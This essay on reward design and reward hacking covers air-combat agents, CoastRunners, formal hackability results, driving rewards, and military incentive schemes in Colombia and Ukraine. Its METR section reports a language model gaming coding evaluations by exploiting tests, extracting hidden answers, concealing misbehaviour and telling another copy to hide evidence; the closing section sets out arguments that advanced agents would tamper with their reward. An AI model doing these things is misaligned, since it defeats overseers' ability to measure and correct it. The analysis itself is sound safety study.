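In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent got 7% more shots than Heron's agent, Falco, but took them from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and seek a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin had not intended this and suspect their training setup caused it. To give the agent more practice within firing range, they had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten during training, which made fights longer and a good future position more valuable. They had also left the opponent's health out of both the observations and the reward, so the agent had no reason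 to finish off an opponent that was nearly beaten.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game, although some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. They instead trained their own agents on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat the human pilot 5–0, partly with head-on shots, and its excessive caution mattered only against an opponent that wasn't cautious at all.

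### An agent that learned to ram

In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to fly a simulated aircraft that carried a single missile. The agent had to chase an opponent, lock on to it and fire. It received a large bonus if the missile hit, but the researchers deliberately gave no bonus for bringing the opponent down by ramming it.

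The agent learned both to shoot down its opponent with missiles and to ram it. The researchers report that missile kills, the behaviour they wanted, earned more reward. They don't explain why the agent also learned to ram, but the rest of the reward may explain it. At every step the agent lost points for being far from the opponent and for not flying straight at it, so it lost the least on a collision course. None of the reward's five terms penalised the agent for losing its own aircraft. A collision earned no bonus, but if it ended the episode, it also stopped the agent from losing more points.

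The agent seems to have stopped ramming its opponents. In the best training runs, its missile always hit opponents that flew straight or weaved, and hit circling ones 96.5% of the time. The larger bonus may not fully explain these results, because the agent was also trained to imitate a scripted expert that fired missiles. The opponents never fought back, and a real designer would have to consider how the agent behaves against opponents that do.

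### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022 four organisations, including the Johns Hopkins laboratory and Shield AI, which bought Heron, flew their agents on the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16, against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but some differences from the simulation results. Even small differences can matter in a dogfight. Pope and colleagues had found that running the same network on another type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about one part in a million, and that this sometimes turned a win into a loss.

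Before the jet met a human opponent, the ACE team brought in rules that the simulated agents had never learned. According to The Washington Times (2024), a DARPA video acknowledged that the agent that won 5–0 had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The simulations had also lacked rules against overloading the airframe, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a programme update saying that the team developed new methods to train and test agents for compliance with a longer list:

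- the limits of what the aircraft can safely do
- avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft
- combat training rules
- weapons engagement zones
- clear avenues of fire, meaning that nobody else is in the way of the shot.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose. The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That is four times the separation the training rules require, but the test plan, rather than the agents, may have kept them that far apart. DARPA claims in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates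 AI dogfighting in real jet*.

It is unclear how much of this compliance the agents had learned. The programme update describes training them to comply, but Breaking Defense describes the team encoding safety algorithms, which could mean separate software that blocks forbidden commands. If that software produced the clean record, the record would be weaker evidence about the agents' policies.

Reports also disagree about how many flights support the claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the X-62A made 21 flights without dogfights before the dogfighting began. Kohler's release gives 21 test flights "in total", in a passage covering the period from the first installation of AI agents to the dogfights. Defense News dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, a period that includes the month of the dogfights. The release comes from the organisation that flew the aircraft,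 and the dates support it, so the 21 flights almost certainly include the dogfights. The number of flights in which an agent fought a human must be smaller, and the Air Force has not published it.

All of these results come from the organisations that ran the programme, and officials refused to say how often the agents won, citing national security. Safety pilots were aboard and could switch off the AI at any time, though Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

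The missing win record matters for reward design because, without it, outsiders can't tell how much fighting ability the agents lost when they had to obey the training rules. Those rules forbid the head-on shots that Falco had used to win.

### What the broken rules show

The agents in the simulated dogfights broke a separation rule that nobody had given them, through the reward or in any other way, so their behaviour is not evidence of agents going rogue. The human pilot broke the rule too. Aviation Week notes that the limits on distance and gunshot angle would not apply in real air combat, and Banger said that against an enemy he would love an autonomous system to take the shot he is trained to avoid. DARPA wanted agents that could win dogfights, the simulator scored damage to the opponent, and the agents became very good at causing it. Much of the aggression was what the designers wanted,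 which makes this a weaker example of reward hacking than the robot that sweeps plates onto the floor.

But the risk of collision, which the separation rule is meant to reduce, remains in war. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose a simulated fight, taking damage and going below the hard deck, but not colliding. If training doesn't penalise collisions, an agent has no incentive to avoid them, and a real collision would probably destroy both aircraft. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that F-16 and F/A-18 crews had been in dozens of mid-air collisions over the past few decades. A designer who dropped the 500-foot rule for combat would still need to give the agent some incentive not to hit the other aircraft.

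Pilots need a clear avenue of fire in war as well as in training, but the AlphaDogfight Trials couldn't test whether an agent would check for one. The simulation contained only the two fighters, so an agent could not hit a friendly aircraft or an airliner beyond its target. The trials support the claim that agents learn what their training rewards, but they provide no evidence about how often such an agent would harm a bystander.

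### Later agents

The X-62A's combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May that year the AI-controlled jet carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as it pursued a crewed aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour. However, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face non-cooperative adversaries, and that its missions were limited to air-to-air combat.

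The Air Force has since begun to close the gap on sensors. In tests in April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes the live data as noisy, so the agent lacked one of the unrealistic advantages Falco had enjoyed. The intercepts show what the agent could do, but Lockheed Martin does not say what reward, if any, it learned from.

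The same month, the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force has started testing more F-16s that AI agents can fly, under a programme called VENOM.

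We have to return to simulation to find a later agent whose reward is public. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of aircraft to fight each other in a two-dimensional simulator. With several aircraft on each side, an agent could now shoot down a friendly one, which the researchers penalised by 2 points. An aircraft earned between 1 and 2 points for destroying an opponent, lost 2 if an opponent destroyed it, and lost 5 if it left the map.

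The researchers chose these values so that failures would outweigh kills. Destroying one opponent and one friendly aircraft never earns a total above zero, but destroying a second opponent brings the total to between 0 and 2 points. An agent that could reach two opponents only by firing through a friendly aircraft would therefore usually gain by doing so, just as the warehouse robot would still break the glass if the penalty were too small.

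A separate "commander" policy tells each aircraft whether to fight or escape, and which opponent to attack. The researchers left the penalty for friendly kills out of the commander's reward. The aircraft had already trained with that penalty, so they may avoid hitting each other anyway, just as Lockheed Martin's policies stayed above the hard deck. The commander loses a point when one of its aircraft is destroyed, but its reward gives it no separate reason to keep them out of each other's line of fire.

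## When the measured score differs from what was wanted

The air combat agents were a weak example of reward hacking because their designers wanted most of the aggression. The best-known example, which comes from a video game, is much clearer.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that this score would reflect success in the race.

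The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The crashes were side effects because they did not affect the score, while the circling was reward hacking because it earned more points than racing. A stronger learning algorithm would not have fixed this, as the agent was already collecting more points than people could. OpenAI suggested training agents to imitate human players or having people judge whole episodes, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling.

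### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π over many episodes. One reward function, the proxy, gives J_proxy, and another, which captures what the designer wants, gives J_true. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

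J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the score and makes the real result worse, and *unhackable* if no such change exists. The definition doesn't depend on whether training would make the change, because nobody can reliably predict the path training takes.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the second robot. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, this reversal cannot happen. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless as long as together they are worth no more than any single room the reward counts.

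Giving the robot equal rewards for rooms the owner values differently can also be harmless or harmful, depending on how much the owner values each room. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. Cleaning more rooms is then never worse for the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot still scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, and the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3.

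In these examples the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Most policies in training act partly at random, and for these even the apparently safe proxy, which counts the attic and bedroom, fails. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

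Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. An agent can learn nothing from a proxy that gives every policy the same return, so any useful proxy that ranks even two policies differently from the true reward is hackable.

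This is because average return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each combination of situation and action. The weight is how often the policy produces that combination, with later occurrences counting for less. For each reward function, there is therefore a direction of change in these frequencies that raises its return fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and such small changes are possible when policies can act at random. The problem remains even if a designer considers only policies that already score well on the proxy. But if the designer considers only a finite list of policies, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists.

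The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is safe enough in practice. Still, a designer can almost never assume that a proxy is safe just because it looks like a simpler version of the real goal.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

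Reward shaping deliberately adds proxies, so it can easily make the measured score differ from what was wanted. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of an agent on a grid that earns 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. The agent can keep earning points forever by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back towards it.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that gives every state of the world a number, such as how close the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

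F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount factor. Over an episode of T steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the intermediate terms cancel, and the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and the best policy stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other extra reward based on the agent's moves between states preserves the best policy in every environment.

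Rewarding changes in potential would stop the table-clearing robot from earning points by repeatedly setting down the same plate. If the potential is the number of plates beside the sink, and there is no discounting, the robot gains a point for setting a plate down and loses one for picking it up, so the loop earns nothing. At the end of the episode the potential returns to zero, which cancels the remaining points and leaves only the real reward. A boat whose potential was based on its distance from the finish would likewise have gained nothing by circling.

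The guarantee covers only the best policy, so a half-trained agent may behave differently with shaping than without it. Knox notes that engineers often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, one of which is that the agent can learn a separate value for each state, as it can on a small grid. Shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward, so if that reward leaves out bystanders, a correctly shaped version will too.

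### More capable agents, worse results

A proxy may be hackable in theory without any agent finding the hack. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents find such hacks more often. They used four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced one quantity with a related one, and one measured traffic only near a junction. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy and also scored them on the true reward. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

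With five of the nine proxies, agents ended up with a low true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

The clearest drop happened at a motorway junction. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and let the others pass. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If it merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres a second. If it stops, the others travel at 30, which raises the average speed to 28.5. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before setting off, the average time for a three-kilometre journey rises from 120 seconds to 130.

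An engineer who tested only the smaller agents would have seen no problem and could not have predicted one by extrapolating from the results. Pan and colleagues therefore suggested comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging unusual behaviour.

In Riverraid, the plane normally earns points by destroying enemies. The researchers instead rewarded agents for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger agents shot less but survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which let them survive without shooting.

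The researchers designed the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. The count may also miss some failures. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the agent's true reward rose and then fell, but they do not seem to have counted that proxy among the five.

### Cheating in a test of ability

A proxy can also mislead people who are trying to measure what an agent can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses a passing score as a proxy for having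 done the work.

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

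The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks.

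METR tested a finished model, so its results do not establish that a reward taught the model to cheat. A reward for passing tests would favour cheating, but METR believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed METR's post, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low count of detected cheating is itself a proxy for honesty, and it could become misleading if developers train against it.

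### Crashing or staying parked

Engineers would rather find a bad reward before training a physical machine than after it crashes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out a way to do this with arithmetic alone. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return of a particular drive.

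They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Everyone would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road, then loses 1 for crashing. It finishes with 3 points, while a parked car has none. In one of the published rewards he describes, a car earns up to 1 point per time step for speed and loses 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

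A second test measures how much risk a reward allows. Write p for the probability that a trip ends in a crash, and G for the return of each outcome. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward when

p × G(crash) + (1 − p) × G(success) = G(parked)

Knox and colleagues write the equation with p as the chance of success, but the calculation is the same. Solving for the crash probability gives

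p = (G(success) − G(parked)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 points for a successful trip, loses 50 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. The reward favours driving if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six (10/60), even though the penalty is five times the bonus. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4 points per trip, so training would favour sending it out over leaving it parked.

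Knox and colleagues converted each reward's break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with figures for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored better than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The researchers made a rough estimate of the drunk teenager's collision rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37, but errors in it could hardly close a gap that large. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and they accept that it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

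One argument for mild crash penalties is that a severe one may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. With either method, the final reward reflects how bad a crash is.

Knox and colleagues tested the reward functions, not how the trained agents drove. An agent trained on a lenient reward may still drive carefully, because a crash prevents it from earning points on the rest of the trip. Their calculations also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Still, it is worrying that the teams seem to have relied on watching their agents. All eight that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.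 This process tends to catch blatant failures, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no boat-style loops in the driving papers. But a reward adjusted this way may work only in the conditions the engineers tested.

The same arithmetic applies to weapons. In the simulation by Selmonaj and colleagues, hitting an opponent earns 1 to 2 points and hitting a friendly aircraft loses 2. If a shot is certain to hit one or the other and holding fire earns nothing, firing has the higher expected return whenever the chance of hitting the friendly aircraft is below one in three, or below one in two for the most valuable opponent. These values come from a simulator, so this is not a criticism of a real weapon, but a reviewer with a real weapon's reward function could do the same check before anyone trained the weapon.

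### Colombia's false positives

Armed forces have also scored people for killing. After Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, the army expanded its campaign against left-wing guerrillas and rewarded soldiers for killing them. Some soldiers murdered civilians, put weapons on the bodies and reported the dead as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The UN's human rights commissioner has said there may have been as many as 5,000.

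*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) reports that soldiers could earn money, leave, medals and promotion. One soldier said that his unit would get 15 days' leave for a killing, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays. A secret army directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. It limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. No senior officer had to approve an operation in advance, and soldiers could use intelligence produced afterwards to justify a killing. The payments were officially for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them.

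The army wanted fewer guerrillas, but it counted bodies that its units could present as guerrillas. Acemoglu and colleagues put this into a model, which in simplified form is

measured result = guerrillas killed + α × civilians presented as guerrillas

The number α (alpha), from 0 to 1, represents how easily soldiers can pass off a murder as a combat death. Where courts investigate killings well, α is low. In the model, stronger rewards increase murders most where courts are weak and where commanders care most about their results.

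To test this, the researchers built a dataset covering 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. The figures on killings came from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation in Colombia that gathers reports from clergy and the press. Its count is conservative, at 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011. The researchers measured the weakness of local courts by the share of all complaints against public officials between 1995 and 1999 that concerned judicial staff. They measured ambition by the rank of the brigade commander. Because the army was short of generals, it had put colonels in charge of many brigades, and a colonel still needed to win promotion to general, which is very hard in the Colombian military.

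The researchers then asked whether false positives rose more in places with weak courts or with colonels in command during the reward period, which they dated from 2003 to 2008. In their regressions, they controlled for lasting differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes in each year.

Nationally, the average municipality had 0.010 false-positive incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008, and 0.007 afterwards. When the rewards began, incidents in which the army killed real rebels rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44 a year, and fewer rebels died in them.

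The increase was larger where courts were weaker, as measured by the share of complaints that concerned judicial staff. The estimated coefficient for the logarithm of one plus the number of incidents was 0.159 (standard error 0.039), which compares a place where no complaints concerned judicial staff with one where all of them did. In a typical municipality the share was about 7%, which gives an effect of around 0.011, or nearly a tenth of the average number of incidents. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that raising every court to the best level in the data would have reduced false positives by about 10%, and putting generals in charge everywhere would have reduced them by 6–7%. Either change would have altered the killing of real rebels by only about 2% or less.

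The evidence suggests that soldiers murdered the civilians rather than killing them by accident in heavier fighting. If heavier fighting were the cause, places with weak courts should also have seen more rebels killed, since soldiers there could count accidental deaths as successes too. The estimate for rebels was instead slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Physical evidence also pointed to murder, as some bodies had been carelessly staged, with boots on the wrong feet or an unfired gun in the hand.

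The researchers say their estimates are not causal, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The evidence on colonels is weaker than the evidence on courts, and it loses statistical significance without the control variables. The estimates also don't measure how many people died because of the rewards, since the rewards affected the whole country at once. The national figures suggest that the rewards had a much larger effect than either courts or commanders.

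False positives almost disappeared after 2008, even though colonels went on to lead a larger share of brigades than before. This is evidence against the explanation that colonels simply had less experience and poorer control of their troops. The end of the rewards may not fully explain the drop, which followed a public outcry over the army's murder of 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government also dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit to investigate.

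Courts mattered because they could stop a false report from counting. In 2010 a UN investigator cited estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the share of complaints against judicial staff rose in areas with more colonels in command, and they report cases of officers working to corrupt or block the courts. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it *reward tampering* when an agent interferes with the process that produces its score, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking.

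### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine rewards military units for confirmed strikes through a scheme called ePoints, or Army of Drones Bonus. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and each weapon or vehicle they destroy. They spend the points on more drones and other equipment in a government online shop. Units must normally submit at least two videos of each strike, and staff in Kyiv check the footage. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* says more than 400 units have joined.

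The point values are now classified. Earlier figures vary, partly because the government keeps changing them:

- A soldier was worth 6 points, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*, and officials doubled the value in autumn 2025. Janes gives the later figure of 12.
- A destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. But a drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank was worth only 8.
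- A multiple rocket launcher earned up to 50 points in the BBC's account and up to 70 in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025).
- An enemy drone pilot earned 25 points, according to the same commander. The Washington Post reports that pilots are worth twice as much as infantry.

The scheme seems to affect what soldiers do, as its designers intended. Stepanenko, an analyst, says in *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) that soldiers could previously concentrate on infantry and tanks right in front of them. They now have a reason to go after harder targets, such as barracks and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Her account suggests the earlier values favoured easy targets over important ones, a mild form of the problem in the boat race.

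There are other signs of distortion, though none is severe. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* reports that some infantry units created drone teams to earn points. One pilot said that when a Russian vehicle appears, "there's basically a line of drones waiting to strike it". Such queues might be wasteful, but they might form even without points, because Russian vehicles had become rare. Ukrainian officials say drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026. The Post attributes the high toll partly to the increased points and partly to Russia's practice of sending masses of infantry forward.

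None of these reports describes units faking strikes or presenting civilians as soldiers. The checks are also much stronger than in Colombia, where soldiers could invent a battle and often nobody investigated. In the Colombian model, α is probably much lower. But video can prove a hit without settling whether the attack was lawful. The Post describes footage in which a soldier throws his hands above his head as a drone approaches, then runs. The reporters plausibly interpret the gesture as panic. In a similar video, a checker might have to decide whether a man was trying to surrender, and the drone unit would have an interest in the answer.

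Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that developers are using the scheme's records of verified strikes to train AI models. It doesn't say what the models do or how they learn. If units choose targets for their points, the records will contain many more strikes on high-scoring targets than on low-scoring ones. A model trained on them could learn the priorities of the points table even if its developers never rewarded it for killing.

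### How far soldiers resemble trained agents

In both cases somebody rewards a measurement, and behaviour shifts towards whatever raises it. How much harm follows depends on how accurate the measurement is. Colombia's courts had the same role as a penalty for broken glass in the warehouse, because a murder that no court examines goes unpunished. The comparison also suggests that strong rewards become more dangerous when checks are weak, whether they go to an agent that trains for billions of steps or to an ambitious colonel.

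But the Colombian soldiers knew that the army's stated aim was to defeat guerrillas, and they staged the bodies because they knew an honest report would earn them nothing. The boat agent found the lagoon by trial and error, without knowing that anyone wanted it to finish a race, so it could not have set out to deceive OpenAI. A soldier can also plan a kind of murder that nobody has tried before, whereas a simple learning agent has to stumble on a loophole before training can reinforce it.

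For the same reason, different remedies work for soldiers and trained agents. A soldier may refuse out of conscience, or because he has heard that a colleague went to prison. Some soldiers testified about what their units had done. An agent like the one in the boat race changes only when engineers change its training or override its actions. False positives fell sharply once Colombia withdrew its incentives, but a trained policy usually runs without any reward, so cancelling the reward after deployment would not change its behaviour.

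Language-model agents are harder to classify. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. Engineers therefore can't assume, as they could with the boat, that an agent will exploit a faulty score openly. This evidence does not establish that the model understands an incentive in the way a soldier does.

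## Whether the reward becomes the agent's goal

Researchers disagree about whether a machine trained by reward comes to pursue the reward itself, as a soldier does when he stages a combat death to get leave or a medal. Some argue that a capable enough agent will, and that it will interfere with whatever supplies the reward. Others argue that reward only shapes an agent's habits, so the agent need not pursue it. A more recent view is that training can produce either kind of agent, or other kinds, and that an agent's rewards during training aren't enough to tell which kind it is.

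### The argument that agents will pursue reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. They conclude that when people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may infer that they like the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this.

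The table-clearing robot, which earns a point when its camera shows a bare tabletop, can illustrate the problem. Suppose it keeps learning after delivery and plans far ahead. Two explanations fit everything it has seen. Under explanation T, points come from a bare table. Under explanation C, they come from a camera image of a bare table. Bayes' rule gives the robot's relative confidence in the two:

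P(C | data) / P(T | data) = [P(data | C) / P(data | T)] × [P(C) / P(T)]

Both explanations predicted every past point equally well, so the fraction in the first bracket equals 1. The robot's relative confidence in them therefore stays the same, however many tables it clears.

The robot could test T by holding a photograph of a bare table in front of the camera. If it receives a point, T is wrong. It will receive one, because the engineers based the reward on the camera image, and it will have learned that it can score without touching a plate.

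Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Say it averages 0.8 points a dinner, could get 1 by controlling the picture, and gives C a 10% chance of being right. The robot gives up one dinner's reward, 0.8 points, to run the experiment. With 1,000 dinners ahead, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 999, or about 20 points. With ten ahead, the expected gain is only 0.18 points, less than the 0.8 given up, so the robot does better to keep clearing tables. This is why one remedy Cohen and colleagues discuss is *myopia*, building agents that plan only a short way ahead. They also discuss other remedies, including imitation learning and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them.

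Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its surroundings work.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its goal is the physical reward signal.
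- It can test that idea cheaply.
- If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The agent's opponents in the last assumption's game are people, because an agent that controls its own score has a reason to stop anyone from taking that control away.

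Cohen acknowledges that some of these assumptions fail for ordinary systems. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably be strongly biased against the theory that its reward is the physical signal, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that has stopped learning can't learn from an experiment. Cohen also limits the claim to agents capable of taking over the world, and doesn't expect human-level AI to be an existential danger except by helping to create something more advanced.

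### The argument that reward only trains

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target, as *Two notions of a goal* notes. His argument starts from the policy-gradient update, in which the return only scales the change to the network and is usually not an input to the policy. When the robot detects a plate, carries it to the kitchen and earns a point, training strengthens whatever computation led from the plate to the carrying. This process doesn't have to give the network a concept of a score.

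Suppose a robot trained to clear plates from tables has a button on its back that adds points to its reward. If it never pressed the button in training, it has no habit of pressing it. A cleverer robot might later work out what the button does, but by then its habits concern plates. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the plates where they are, so a robot that pursues clear tables has a reason not to press it.

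Human behaviour seems to support the view that an agent trained with rewards need not make reward its goal. People learn partly through a reward system in the brain, yet few of them devote their lives to stimulating it directly.

Cohen's essay answers both points. It grants that an agent could collect a lot of reward at chess just by trying to win. But an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, must work out what earns points in each game and then do it, which means deliberately pursuing the score. Once the agent found that this works in new games, it would at least consider it elsewhere. On the second point, people are not pure reinforcement learners. They have instincts, such as sexual attraction, that they did not learn from reward, so their lack of interest in dopamine is weak evidence about machines.

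The reply about people is convincing. The video-game argument is weaker because it shows only that some agents must be able to pursue a score when they can see one and need it to learn, not that they would prefer a higher score to a finished task when they already know the task.

Whether reward becomes the goal also depends on the training algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A program that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, because its designers built it to. A network like Centaur or Falco that turns observations directly into control movements has no such search unless training happens to create one.

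Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument. They are trained on text about AI systems and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already produce reasoning about how to score well. If an answer that follows such reasoning earns a reward, training will strengthen the reasoning too.

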